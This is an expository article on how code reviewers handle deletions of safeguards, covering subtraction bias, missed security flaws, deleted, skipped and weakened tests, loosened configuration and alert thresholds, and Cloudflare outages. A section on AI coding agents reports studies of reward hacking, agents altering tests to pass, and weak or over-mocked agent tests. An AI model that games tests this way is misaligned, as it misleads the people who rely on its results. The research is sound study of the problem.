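A well-known 2021 study by Gabrielle Adams and colleagues, a different group from the one at Meta, may seem to bear more directly on deletions. It reported that people who want to improve something tend to add to it and overlook the option of removing something. *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task* (Juvrud, Myers and Nyström, 2024) describes one of the study's eight tasks, in which participants had to steady a Lego platform that rested on a single brick at one corner. They could prop it up with more bricks, or remove the one brick and let the platform sit flat on the layer below. Other tasks included editing text and making patterns symmetrical, according to *More Instructions Make Fewer Subtractions* (Fischer, Winter and colleagues, 2021).

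Attempts to repeat the finding have mostly succeeded. An online catalogue of replications, FORRT's *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*, records one by Fillon and colleagues in which participants produced 1,155 ideas for adding something and 297 for removing something. Juvrud and colleagues had more mixed results with 55 adults in Sweden and the United States. On patterns without a strong visual cue, the adults removed tiles about as often as they added them. The Lego task showed a clear preference for adding, but only when the researchers grouped people who had both added and removed bricks with those who had only added them. The Swedish adults were more likely than the Americans to remove things.

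In *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction*, Uhler, Jordan and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with more than 1,300 people and found that people tended to add rather than remove, as did GPT-4 and GPT-4o. People added less often when removal took fewer steps.

All these experiments asked people to come up with a change, whereas a code reviewer judges a deletion that its author has already proposed. The finding may help explain why developers propose fewer removals than they could, but it doesn't show that reviewers judge proposed removals too leniently.

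If anything, some of the suggested causes of the preference would make reviewers stricter about deletions. Uhler and colleagues summarise arguments that people value additions more highly, give more recognition for them, and see removals as a threat to the status quo. And if additions come to mind more easily, a reviewer who sees the lock disappearing might well suggest keeping it and adding an emailed unlock link. The study by Adams and colleagues is therefore weak support for the claim that reviewers underrate removals.

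### Which security flaws reviewers miss

*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) offers more direct evidence because it examines real reviews from Chromium OS, the open-source project behind the operating system of Google's Chromebooks. It uses a case-control study, a method from medicine that compares two groups with different outcomes and looks back for what might explain the difference.

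One group contained 516 reviews that caught a security flaw. The researchers found these by searching 404,878 reviews for comments with words such as "overflow" or "permission" and then reading the results. The other group contained 374 reviews that let a flaw through. To find these, they took 239 security bugs that the project had since fixed and traced each to the changes that had caused it. The table shows some of the kinds of flaw they compared.

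| Kind of flaw | Caught | Missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 | 0% |
| Failure to release a resource, such as memory | 71 | 4 | 5% |
| Poor coordination between tasks running at once | 109 | 13 | 11% |
| Weak access control | 8 | 58 | 88% |
| Missing or faulty input check | 9 | 72 | 89% |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 | 95% |
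| Failure to verify that data is genuine | 0 | 13 | 100% |

The researchers collected the two groups in different ways, so these percentages are not the chances that a reviewer will miss each flaw, and only the contrast between rows means much. Even that contrast is open to some doubt, because the search words included the names of several dangerous functions and would have picked up comments about them especially well. However, the contrasts are very large.

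Paul and colleagues conclude that reviewers tend to catch flaws they can recognise from a few lines of code and miss those they could find only by running the program or understanding more of it. This is worrying for removals, because typical safeguards include input checks and access controls, such as the shop's account lock.

The table also suggests that the absence of code only partly explains why reviewers miss a problem. Reviewers caught nearly all the cases where code failed to release memory, which is also an omission. The difference may be that a programmer who sees code reserve memory knows that the code should later release it. She has no comparable rule for knowing that a particular function needs an input check, since another part of the program may already have done the checking.

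Familiarity with the code seems to help reviewers catch flaws. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the 890 reviews and found that reviewers did better when they had taken part in a larger share of a file's earlier reviews, and worse when the change touched more folders. Having done more reviews in total was linked to slightly worse results. The researchers suggest that people who review a great deal may become tired or hurried. Another possible explanation is that it helps to know why the lines in a particular file are there, and reviewers don't learn that from general experience.

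### Deletions that are hard to trace

Most of these flaws probably came from code that developers had written or altered, not from deleted safeguards. We can't tell from the study how many came from deletions, partly because of how it traced flaws to their origins. It used a version of SZZ, a standard technique for finding the change that caused a bug. SZZ takes the lines that a repair removed or altered and looks up the last earlier change to each of them. This can't identify a change that only deleted lines, because those lines were already gone before the repair.

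In the login example, suppose that attackers break in after the deletion and the shop responds by restoring the three lines. This repair only adds lines, so ordinary SZZ has nothing to trace. The version that Paul and colleagues used would look at the lines just above and below the restored ones, which find the account and check the password. Someone may have written those two lines years earlier, but the method would wrongly identify the change that introduced them, rather than the deletion, as the source of the flaw. The researchers inspected every result by hand and could correct such errors, but they would have had to find the deletion elsewhere in the project's history.

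Rezk, Kamei and McIntosh (2021), in *The Ghost Commit Problem When Identifying Fix-Inducing Changes*, measured how common these blind spots are in 14 open-source projects of the Apache Software Foundation. Between 1.05% and 4.60% of changes only removed lines, so SZZ cannot detect them. About 40% of a sample of 307 such changes cleaned up code, much of it unused. Between 6% and 12% of bug repairs only added lines, and nearly half of a sample of those repairs added a check, such as a test for an empty value. Some of these checks may have been deleted earlier, but most had probably never been written.

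Data from the Linux kernel give a rough idea of how often pure deletions cause bugs. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023) used a large set of kernel repairs whose bug-introducing changes were already known, so the count didn't depend on SZZ. Changes that added no lines made up 585 of 79,649 cases, or 0.73%. The share of such changes was higher in every one of the Apache projects. If pure deletions are about as common in the kernel as in those projects, they cause fewer known bugs than other changes do, and reviewers would be right to trust the average deletion more.

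The comparison is loose because it sets the bugs of one project against the habits of others. It also leaves out undiscovered harm and removals that come with some added lines. Even if deletions carry a low risk on average, the few that remove a safeguard could still carry a high one.

### Asking reviewers to think about security

Reviewers may also miss a lost safeguard because they are not thinking about security. *An Exploratory Study on Regression Vulnerabilities* (2022) examined 72 Mozilla bug reports in which fixing one bug had introduced a security flaw. Developers had discussed security in only 6% of them. In interviews, five of the developers involved said that they did not aim to avoid new vulnerabilities when they fixed a bug, and that they relied on tools to catch them.

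*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a simple instruction would change what reviewers find. It followed the 2021 experiment in which some reviewers found a flaw only after learning that there was one. This time the researchers compared separate groups, so nobody reviewed the same code twice. They asked 150 people, most of them software engineers, to review 160 lines of new code for registering users on a website and to assume that it passed all its tests.

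The code contained two flaws. It wrote the user's private details to a log when a database request failed, and it protected passwords with MD5, a scrambling method that attackers can break quickly. One group received no special instructions, and a second was told to focus on security. The other two groups were also told to focus on security, and each received a checklist. One checklist had 22 general questions, and the other had seven that the researchers chose to suit the code.

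| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged details | Found the weak password protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 1 | 7 |
| Concentrate on security | 41 | 19 | 25 |
| The same, with 22 questions | 35 | 16 | 20 |
| The same, with seven questions | 41 | 19 | 28 |

The instruction made a large difference, and the checklists added nothing that the researchers could distinguish from chance. At least one flaw was found by 72% of the reviewers who received the instruction and 24% of those who didn't, a threefold difference. Braz and colleagues report that reviewers with the instruction were eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure compares odds, which are the number who succeeded divided by the number who failed.

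Participants without instructions who missed the logged details most often said they had been concentrating on something other than security. One had been looking at the code's structure and readability, but doubted that looking for security problems would have helped. Three people thought that finding the weak password protection wasn't their job, and one of them assumed there would be a separate security assessment. The only person without instructions who noticed the logged details worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about this mistake.

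A reviewer who reads the shop's change as a fix for customer complaints could easily be in the same position as the group without instructions. The experiment makes it plausible that one sentence from the author, such as "this removes our limit on password guessing," would make her examine the change differently. It doesn't show this, because both flaws were in new code and the reviewers had no deleted lines to judge.

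No published experiment seems to have compared how reviewers judge deleted code and added code when the danger is the same. The materials from *Less is More* could be adapted for one. Some reviewers would see a change that deletes a line that strips private details from the log. Others would see a change that adds the logging code without that line. Both changes would produce the same finished program and include similar amounts of other work. Reviewers would look for the flaw and rate the risk of the change they saw. They might catch the deletion more easily than the omission because a minus sign marks the deleted line. That result would count against the idea that removals get through review because nobody notices them.

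## How deleted and weakened tests are reviewed

Suppose the shop has a test that enters five wrong passwords and then the right one, and checks that the website still refuses the login. When the developer removes the lock, this test fails and CI marks the pull request with a red cross. She can turn the cross into a green tick by restoring the lock, but also by deleting the test, because CI runs only the tests that remain and normally has no list of the tests that should exist.

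Deleting a failing test removes a safeguard. Unlike deleting a log, it also changes the test results, which the reviewer uses to judge the rest of the pull request. If the deleted test was the only one failing, the reviewer sees all the remaining tests pass and is reassured instead of warned.

Deleting the test can still be correct. If the shop has good reasons to give up the lock, the test checks for behaviour that nobody wants any more, and keeping it would block every later change. The reviewer then needs to judge whether the lock should be removed, but without a failing test she has less reason to consider that question.

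### Three ways to silence a test

Now suppose that the lock still works and the developer changes only the test, perhaps because it sometimes fails for no clear reason. This is the function that it checks:

```python
def log_in(username, password):
    account = find_account(username)
    if account.recent_failures >= MAX_ATTEMPTS:
        lock(account)
        return "Account locked. Contact support."
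    if password_matches(account, password):
        return open_session(account)
    account.recent_failures += 1
    return "Wrong password."
```

Besides the lock test, the shop has a test that enters the right password and expects a session, and another that enters one wrong password and expects the message on the last line. The developer could delete the lock test, or put a marker above it that makes CI skip it. She could also keep it and weaken its assertion:

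```diff
     for attempt in range(MAX_ATTEMPTS):
         log_in("ana", "a wrong password")
     reply = log_in("ana", "the right password")
-    assert reply == "Account locked. Contact support."
+    assert reply is not None
```

The new version accepts any reply at all, including an open session.

Teams can measure how well tests protect their code in several ways. The pass rate is the share of the tests run that pass. Line coverage is the share of lines of code that run at least once during the tests. Mutation testing checks whether the tests can detect faults. A program plants one small bug at a time, reruns the tests, and counts the bug as caught if any test fails. For example, it might plant four bugs in the login function: one skips the check for too many failed logins, one stops the count of failures from rising, one reverses the password check, and one returns nothing after a correct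 password.

| Change | Tests that pass | Lines that run | Planted bugs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Lock test deleted | 2 of 2 | 6 of 8 | 2 of 4 |
| Lock test skipped | 2 of 2, with 1 skipped | 6 of 8 | 2 of 4 |
| Assertion weakened | 3 of 3 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 4 |
| Lock and its test both deleted | 2 of 2 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 3 |

The pass rate is perfect in every row, and only the skipped test shows up in the CI results. Line coverage falls when the developer deletes or skips the test, because no other test runs the two lines that lock the account. In a larger project, another test might run those lines, and coverage wouldn't change. Weakening the assertion doesn't change coverage either, because coverage records whether a line ran, not whether anything checked the outcome. Mutation testing detects all three changes, because the remaining tests pass even when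 the lock doesn't work.

The last row is more troubling because the lock and its test are deleted together. The other tests still run every line that's left, so coverage stays at 100%. Mutation testing gives one small clue, because the tests miss a planted bug that stops the now unused count of failures from rising. If the developer also deletes that count, the tests will catch every bug the mutation testing program can still plant, and all three measures will be perfect for a website with no account lock. The measures show how well the tests match the code, so they can't reveal that the code has lost a protection.

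### How much reviewers discuss tests

When such measures are missing or don't flag the change, the reviewer has to notice it herself. *When Testing Meets Code Review* (Spadini, Aniche and colleagues, 2018) was the first large study of how closely reviewers look at tests. The researchers analysed more than 300,000 reviews from Eclipse, OpenStack and Qt, three open-source projects that used Gerrit, a website where changes must pass review before joining the main code. They also interviewed 12 developers.

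Spadini and colleagues first asked whether tests need review at all. They built a statistical model to predict which files would contain bugs, using nine attributes such as a file's size, its number of authors and how much it had recently changed. The least useful attribute was whether the file was a test, so test files seemed no less prone to defects than production files (the code that users run). This is a reason to be cautious about automatic scoring systems that treat changes to tests as safe. The researchers also cite earlier work in which about half of the projects examined had bugs in their tests. Most of these bugs caused false alarms, but some let faults in production code go unnoticed.

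Reviewers still discussed tests less when a change contained both test and production files. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on 68,892 pull requests from six GitHub projects, including the code editor VSCode and the machine-learning library TensorFlow. The table shows the share of files that received at least one comment in each study.

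| Files in the change | Gerrit, 2018 study | GitHub, 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Production files, alongside tests | 43% | 36% |
| Test files, alongside production code | 29% | 27% |
| Production files only | 44% | 39% |
| Test files only | 48% | 38% |

In mixed changes on Gerrit, the odds that a production file received a comment were 1.90 times the odds for a test file. On GitHub the ratio was lower, at 1.54, mainly because reviewers there commented on a smaller share of production files. They also commented on a slightly smaller share of test files. Projects varied widely. TensorFlow's reviewers were about equally likely to comment on either kind of file, whereas VSCode's wrote only 236 of their 24,796 comments on tests.

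Sun and colleagues then compared the year before each project adopted GitHub Actions with the year after. GitHub Actions, introduced in 2019, can run tests automatically on every pull request. In the data-processing projects Pandas and Spark, the typical share of test files that drew a comment dropped immediately, and in Spark it kept falling. In Flink, VSCode and TensorFlow, the share was at or near zero throughout, so it had little room to fall.

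Across all six projects, the balance of attention between production code and tests did not clearly shift. With VSCode excluded as an outlier, the odds ratio rose by about 39% at the moment of adoption, in favour of production code. Sun and colleagues suggest that reviewers had come to rely on the automatic checks. That fits Pandas and Spark, but two projects and a result that depends on excluding VSCode are weak evidence of a general decline, and other things may have changed in the same months. Among the 770 comments on tests that the researchers classified, those pointing out defects fell from about 28 to 14, but the change in the overall mix of topics could be due to chance.

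If reviewers do trust a passing run, that is reasonable for most changes but not for a deleted test, because the deletion may be why the run passes. Neither study shows how reviewers handle deleted tests. Both count a test file the same way whether the change adds fifty tests to it or deletes one. They also leave out reviews with no comments, where an unnoticed deletion would most likely be. And a reviewer may read a file carefully without commenting on it.

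In the interviews, several developers said their main concern when reviewing was whether the tests covered every path through the production code, especially unusual cases. Checking for this helps with a new feature, because the reviewer can go through the added code and ask which test covers each part. It helps less when a change only deletes a test, because the production code that the test covered is unchanged and doesn't appear in the diff.

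The order in which reviewers read files may also matter. Seven of the interviewed developers started with production code and three with tests. GitHub lists changed files alphabetically, so a folder called "src" comes before one called "tests". *Not One to Rule Them All* (Bouraffa, Brandt and colleagues, 2025) traced the order of reviewers' comments in 23,241 pull requests and found that 45% departed from the alphabetical order. Of those that also contained both production and test files, 29% followed a tests-first order. The paper cites earlier evidence that files further down the list get fewer comments, and describes an experiment in which 93 developers did more than 150 reviews. Those who started with the tests found more of the defects in the tests than those who didn't, and as many of the defects in production code. Showing tests first might therefore be an easy way to draw attention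 to a weakened assertion, though the experiment, as the paper describes it, didn't examine removals separately.

### Why developers delete and disable tests

Reviewers could reasonably pass over deleted tests quickly if nearly all of them were useless. In *Understanding Test Deletion in Java Applications*, Bhatta, Kendemah and Jha (2025) manually confirmed 24,431 test deletions from seven open-source projects. Only 0.47% of all changes deleted tests, and those changes usually deleted one or two. But most of the deleted tests were removed in larger batches, and 83% were deleted along with their entire test class (a group of related tests).

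The researchers worked out the reasons for 7,326 deletions in six of the projects. They classed 91.4% of the tests as obsolete, which usually meant developers had already deleted code the tests called, or were deleting it in the same change. Another 7% still passed, and 1.6% failed. All the failing tests came from one project, where developers had written them as placeholders meant to fail.

These figures suggest that most deleted tests are routine cleanup, but the method would also miss some harmful deletions. The researchers ran each test on the code as it stood just before the deletion, so a test that fails only because of the change that deletes it would still pass. If the shop's developer deleted the three lines of the lock together with the lock test, the researchers would class the test as redundant, their term for deleted tests that still passed. If the lock had been a separate function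 that the test called, they would have classed the test as obsolete. So the lack of genuine failing tests in the data doesn't show that developers rarely delete a test to get a change through.

Of the 518 tests that still passed, 103 reduced coverage when they were deleted, and the researchers found no new tests in the same changes to replace them. Those 103 are about 1.4% of the 7,326 deletions, and all but two came from one project, a code-checking tool called PMD. The median loss was 5% of the lines in the affected code, but one deletion reduced coverage by 34%. The mutation tool could not run on the changes that contained 149 of the 518 tests because of configuration problems. Of the other 369 tests, 66 lowered the share of planted bugs caught when they were deleted. The difficulty of running the tool is one reason actual reviews may lack a measure that works well in a small example.

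In *How Disabled Tests Manifest in Test Maintainability Challenges?* (2021), Kim, Yang and colleagues searched five years of changes to 15 large Java projects for tests that developers had disabled, either with a skip marker or by commenting out the code. They then read the surrounding messages and bug reports for a sample of cases and classified 327 of them by why the test was disabled.

| Reason for disabling the test | Tests | Share |
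|---|---|---|
| It failed because of a bug that developers were still fixing | 81 | 25% |
| It might fail during work on a new or improved feature | 62 | 19% |
| It was flaky | 42 | 13% |
| Someone had to run it by hand, or it was too expensive to run every time | 38 | 12% |
| Nobody gave a reason | 32 | 10% |
| It depended on outside software that had changed or broken | 21 | 6% |
| It was obsolete | 5 | 2% |
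| Other reasons | 46 | 14% |

A flaky test is one that sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, for example because it depends on how quickly a server replies. Developers learn little from its failures and get used to ignoring failed tests, so there is a good case for switching it off. *Test Flakiness' Causes, Detection, Impact and Responses* (2022), a review of research and practitioners' writing, found that the most common advice is to quarantine such tests by moving them to a separate set until someone repairs them. Teams don't always repair them. In the *Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies of Flaky Tests* (2021), five interviewees remembered flaky tests that their teams had deliberately left alone. In the sample that Kim and colleagues studied, developers later switched only 7 of the 42 flaky tests back on.

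The same thing happened with tests that developers had disabled for other reasons. Kim and colleagues followed 3,017 disabled tests. Developers re-enabled 30%, deleted 28% and left 41% disabled through the end of the period, typically for more than two years. Kim and colleagues examined 141 of the tests that stayed disabled and found that in 68% of cases, developers had fixed the original problem but had not turned the test back on. If a reviewer approves a skip marker with the comment "temporary, until we fix the login bug", the marker may well remain after the bug is fixed.

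Obsolete tests make up nine in ten of the deleted tests but only one in fifty of the disabled ones. The studies cover different projects and define their categories differently, so the exact difference isn't reliable. But it is large, and it makes sense, because a developer who is sure a test is useless has no reason to keep it. Disabling a test can look milder than deleting it, since a skip marker adds a line and leaves the test in the file. On this evidence, though, disabling is more often a sign than deletion is that a working protection has gone, at least for a while.

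Neither study covers weakened assertions, so there is no comparable figure for the change that is hardest to detect from the pass rate and coverage. Bhatta and colleagues counted only whole tests, and Kim and colleagues left out partly disabled ones.

### Tests that AI coding agents change

Coding agents are AI models that carry out whole programming tasks, running the tests and revising their work until the task seems complete. When a test fails, an agent can take a shortcut by changing the test, which may be easier than fixing the code.

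In ordinary projects, agents don't seem to delete more tests than people do. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 18,375 merged pull requests that showed traces of an agent with 95,759 that didn't. All came from 391 Java projects between January 2025 and April 2026. Within the same project and for changes of the same size, the odds that a pull request deleted a test were 23% to 49% lower when an agent had taken part. Agents also modified existing tests less often and added new ones more often.

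Restraint about tests may be only part of the reason. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (2026) reports that language models tend to avoid deleting code of any kind, even when a task requires it. In 39 of the 63 programming tasks studied, the tests visible to the model didn't check whether it had made the deletion the researchers considered most important.

Weakened tests are harder to count than deleted ones. As one sign of weakening, Milanese and colleagues looked for modified tests that had lost their explicit check, meaning that they no longer contained an assertion or anything similar that could make them fail. This method wrongly flags a test when a developer moves its assertion into a shared helper function, which weakens nothing. It also misses the shop's weakened test, because a vague assertion that accepts any reply still counts as a check. Milanese and colleagues also found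 that the odds of adding an assertion to a modified test were 31% higher in agents' pull requests. But they counted an edited assertion as one removal and one addition, so the shop's change would count as adding an assertion.

Agents may also overlook tests that have stopped checking anything useful. Milanese and colleagues describe an experiment by Shang and colleagues (2026) in which three coding agents had to update tests after a code change. The agents could repair failing tests, but they did worst on tests that still passed and did not check the new behaviour, because they worked by responding to failures. An agent that found the shop's weakened lock test would probably leave it alone for the same reason.

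Other studies have looked at all the test code that agents write. Banik (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, examined 86,156 changes to test files by five agents and found weak or no explicit checks in 80.2% of them. This figure may overstate the problem, since a change may touch only the set-up of a test that has a good assertion elsewhere. It also has no human baseline. Milanese and colleagues compared agents' pull requests with others and found that the new tests in agents' pull requests contained an explicit check more often. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) compared small samples of test files and found that agents' assertions were not dramatically weaker than people's.

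An agent's test can still look stronger than it is. One reason is the overuse of mocks, which are stand-ins for real parts of a program. If a test of the shop's login replaces the lock with a mock that always refuses, the test will pass even when the real lock is broken. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 36% of agents' changes to tests added mocks, compared with 26% of other changes to tests. A test can also fail to check the change it accompanies. Qi and colleagues studied agents' speed improvements, including 28 that maintainers had merged with tests that could be run on the old, slow code. In 17 cases the tests passed on the old code too, so they couldn't have shown that the improvement worked. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,882 pull requests by agents in Java and Python projects. Where an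 agent had changed both code and tests, its tests increased coverage beyond that of the existing tests in only 36% of the Java cases and 23% of the Python ones.

Deliberate cheating is easier to see in experiments than in project histories. Researchers use the term reward hacking for when a model gets a good score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, and altering tests is one form of it. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the share of attempts that used such an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, all models from 2025. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) examined five sets of agent tasks and found that successes achieved by breaking the rules generally became more common with each new release, until the trend reversed with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1. The models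 were not all run under the same conditions, so the trend is only a rough guide. Both studies also count many kinds of cheating together, so their rates are not rates of test deletion.

The EvilGenie benchmark (Gabor et al., 2025) gave agents programming problems in a setting where they could alter the tests. According to *SpecBench* (2026), AI judges detected the cheating better than held-out tests, which the agent never sees. Held-out tests can reveal that a program gives wrong answers, but they can miss an agent that tampered with the visible tests and also produced a working program.

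No one knows how often maintainers merge changes in which an agent has deleted or weakened a test. Milanese and colleagues included only merged pull requests, so they couldn't calculate an acceptance rate. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) compared agents' pull requests with and without tests and found that maintainers merged the two groups at largely similar rates.

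This is weak evidence about removals, because most of the pull requests with tests probably added them. To learn how maintainers treat removals, researchers would have to look only at pull requests that delete, skip or weaken a test, and check whether that test still had a purpose.

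## Changes that loosen configuration or switch off logs and monitors

The shop can lose its account lock without any change to the code or the tests. `MAX_ATTEMPTS` is a setting that the program reads from a separate file or database. If someone raises it from 5 to 5,000, the lock test still passes, because the test enters `MAX_ATTEMPTS` wrong passwords before the right one, and the website still refuses the login after 5,000 failures.

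A settings change is often a single value, and the diff seldom shows what the program does with it. Engineers keep settings apart from code partly so that they can change them quickly, sometimes without a pull request or CI. According to Cloudflare (2026), the company released new software in stages and automatically reversed it if measurements looked wrong, but new settings used to skip these stages and reach 90% of servers within seconds. That speed is valuable when engineers need to block an attack or undo a mistake, but it leaves no time to notice that a new value is wrong.

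Some companies treat settings more like code. Facebook's engineers make thousands of configuration changes a day, according to *Misconfiguration prevention and error cause detection for distributed-cloud applications* (2024), and these go through automatic checks and code review. A check on the form of a value can catch a word where the program needs a number, but not 5,000 in place of 5. The same paper describes ctests, a method that runs a program's tests with the values the live system will use. This would help the shop only if a test used a fixed number of guesses, for example by entering ten wrong passwords and expecting a refusal.

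Settings that control who can see what are especially hard to test, partly because a setting's effect depends on the data it applies to. *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (2025) argues that changes to these settings deserve the same testing as code, but it identifies no existing method that is practical and ready to use on modern web applications, and proposes its own. In one of the paper's examples, revealing the vulnerability with a test required knowing that a particular folder existed on the server.

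### How often configuration causes trouble

Configuration problems accounted for 24.5% of the incidents in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025). More than half of these were plain mistakes, such as starting too few copies of a model. Missing or disabled settings, the category closest to removing a safeguard, made up 5.0% of all incidents, but this category also includes fixed limits that were too strict when traffic surged. The figures don't show how risky a typical settings change is, because that also depends on how many changes caused no incident.

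*Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (2026) sorted 2,613 questions from the programming website Stack Overflow about Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The largest group, 23.8%, concerned access and privileges. Questions like these probably underrepresent loosened settings, because a programmer who is locked out of her own system will ask for help, while one who has accidentally let everyone in may not know anything is wrong.

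Some evidence suggests that reviewers take certain configuration changes seriously. *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution* (2026) studied the changes that engineers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, made in response to incidents. A disproportionate share were in projects that consist largely of configuration. The post-incident changes had higher priority than other changes but took longer to review, which surprised the researchers. However, these engineers had just seen something fail, and reviewers may be less careful with a one-line settings change when there has been no recent incident.

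### A monitor that can't raise an alarm

Suppose the shop has a monitor that alerts an engineer when customers, or attackers, enter more than 1,000 wrong passwords in a minute. During big sales, so many people log in that ordinary typing errors set it off. After the third false alarm at night, an engineer changes the threshold:

```diff
 failed_logins:
   window: 1 minute
-  alert_above: 1000
+  alert_above: 100000
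   notify: on-call engineer
```

The description, "Stop false alarms during sales", is accurate, but the diff doesn't show how many failed logins the shop normally gets. Suppose sales produce up to 1,200 failed logins a minute, an attack last spring produced 6,000, and the servers can handle at most 20,000 login attempts a minute.

| Alert above | Sale (1,200 a minute) | Attack (6,000 a minute) | Servers at full capacity (20,000 a minute) |
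|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | False alarm | Alert | Alert |
| 2,000 | No alert | Alert | Alert |
| 10,000 | No alert | No alert | Alert |
| 100,000 | No alert | No alert | No alert |

With the threshold at 100,000 failed logins, the monitor can never raise an alert, because the servers would reach their limit first. It still runs, counts failed logins and appears on the list of active monitors, probably marked as healthy. A threshold of 2,000 would have stopped the false alarms and still caught an attack like last spring's.

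A reviewer could find the problem by asking when the alert would last have gone off under the new threshold. An automatic test could catch it by replaying the spring attack and checking that the alert goes off, but a test that only checks whether the monitor exists would still pass.

### The Cloudflare outage of December 5, 2025

Cloudflare's firewall, which was also at the center of its 2019 outage, holds part of each web request in memory while it looks for attacks. In the first week of December 2025, news broke of a serious vulnerability in React, a popular framework for building websites. According to Cloudflare's postmortem (2025), engineers began gradually releasing a change that raised the limit on how much of each request the firewall holds from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte, to protect as many customers as possible.

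During the release, they noticed that an internal tool for testing new firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size. They turned the tool off because they didn't need it at the time and it had no effect on customers' traffic. This second change went through the company's global configuration system, which delivered it to every server within seconds.

Each firewall rule has a filter, which selects some requests, and an action, such as "block" or "log". The action "execute" makes the firewall run another set of rules, and the testing tool relied on a rule of this kind. To turn it off, the engineers used a killswitch that Cloudflare had built to disable misbehaving rules quickly. They had used the killswitch successfully before and followed the written procedure, but nobody had ever applied it to an "execute" rule. In simplified form, the firewall's code worked like this:

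```python
if not switched_off(rule):
    rule.outcome = run(rule)

# later, when the firewall gathers the results
if rule.action == "execute":
    rule.outcome.results = all_results[rule.outcome.position]
```

The first part correctly skipped the rule. The second part tried to read the rule's outcome because its action was still "execute", but the skipped rule had none. The program stopped with an error, and the visitor got a blank page.

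| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:47 | The change starts to reach the servers, and errors begin |
| 08:48 | It has reached the whole network |
| 08:50 | Cloudflare declares an incident after automatic alerts |
| 09:11 | Engineers reverse the change |
| 09:12 | All traffic flows normally again |

The outage lasted about 25 minutes. It affected customers who used both an older version of Cloudflare's proxy, the program that passes traffic to websites, and the company's standard set of firewall rules. These customers accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's HTTP traffic, and almost every request to their sites failed. The faulty code had gone unnoticed for many years. The newer version of the proxy didn't have the fault.

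The testing tool was a safeguard, because it could reveal a bad rule before customers received it. But the outage happened because switching the tool off exposed an old bug, not because the tool was missing. The postmortem mentions no bad rule that got through while it was off. Switching off any other "execute" rule in the same way would probably have exposed the bug too, even if that rule protected nothing. In 2019, by contrast, Cloudflare had lost a limit that could have helped stop a runaway pattern.

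A removal can therefore do harm by disrupting the remaining code or leaving it unprotected. The engineers were right that running the tool had no effect on customers, but turning it off still could. Trying the change on a few servers would have shown the effect within minutes.

The engineers released the larger memory size gradually but turned off the tool everywhere at once. They may have thought the shutdown was safer than the memory change, or they may have used the killswitch because it was the standard way to disable a rule. The killswitch always used the fast system, because its purpose was to stop trouble quickly. The postmortem doesn't report how anyone rated the risk of either change, so the outage isn't clear evidence that engineers underrate removals.

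### Releasing settings in stages

Less than three weeks earlier, on November 18, another configuration change had interrupted Cloudflare's traffic for about two hours and ten minutes. After the December outage, the company put repairs ahead of all other work and finished them in spring 2026. The main result is Snapstone. According to Cloudflare, this system packages a configuration change, releases it in stages, and reverses it if monitoring detects signs of trouble. Cloudflare now releases most, but not all, internal configuration changes in stages.

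Cloudflare also wrote down its engineering rules and had an AI reviewer check code against them. If the AI reviewer finds a possible violation, people must review the change further. One rule requires programs to check that the services they depend on are in the expected state. The company believes such rules, applied during review, would have prevented both outages. That is plausible but hard to confirm, especially for the December bug, which was years old and might never have been seen by an AI reviewer that looked only at new changes.

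Staged releases would very likely have limited the December outage, because errors began as soon as the change arrived. They would not reveal the shop's raised alert threshold, just as a canary would not reveal the shop's missing account lock. Snapstone therefore works well for removals that disrupt other code, but not for the loss of protection itself.

Another of Cloudflare's repairs can temporarily remove protection. If the bot detection service receives a file it can't read, it now uses the last good version. If there is none, it lets traffic through with reduced protection, which engineers call failing open. This is better than an outage for most customers, but visitors won't notice that a protection is missing because the websites keep working. The company needs a log or an alert to find out.

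The repair work also caused an outage, which Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, called prefixes, and Cloudflare announces them to the rest of the internet. Engineers wanted to replace a risky manual procedure for removing prefixes with an automatic one. The new program was supposed to request only the prefixes awaiting deletion, but it left the filter's value blank, so the server returned every prefix. The program then began deleting them one after another.

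A blank value turned a request for a few items into a request for everything, which had much the same effect as loosening a setting. The code had passed review and initial testing, but both had focused on the steps a customer would take. An engineer stopped the process after it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 prefixes. The incident lasted more than six hours, most of them spent restoring the old settings.

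### The cost of losing a log or monitor

A reviewer who asks whether the shop's new alert threshold makes a break-in more likely may well be right to answer no, since a monitor doesn't prevent an attack from starting. But the expected harm still rises, because each break-in lasts longer and does more damage.

Suppose an attacker is getting into 30 accounts an hour, and the shop needs an hour to stop him once it knows. If an alert goes off immediately, he gets into 30 accounts. If the shop finds out only when customers complain three days later, he gets into 2,190 accounts over 73 hours. The chance of an attack is the same in both cases, but the damage is 73 times as great without the alert.

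A monitor can also give engineers time to act before customers notice a problem. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues, 2025) compares operators' and users' reports of a GitHub failure on July 13, 2020. GitHub began investigating at 4:06 UTC, early morning in Europe and late evening in the United States, before any users had reported a problem. By 5:53 it had found the cause and started recovery. User reports increased later in the morning, as people began work.

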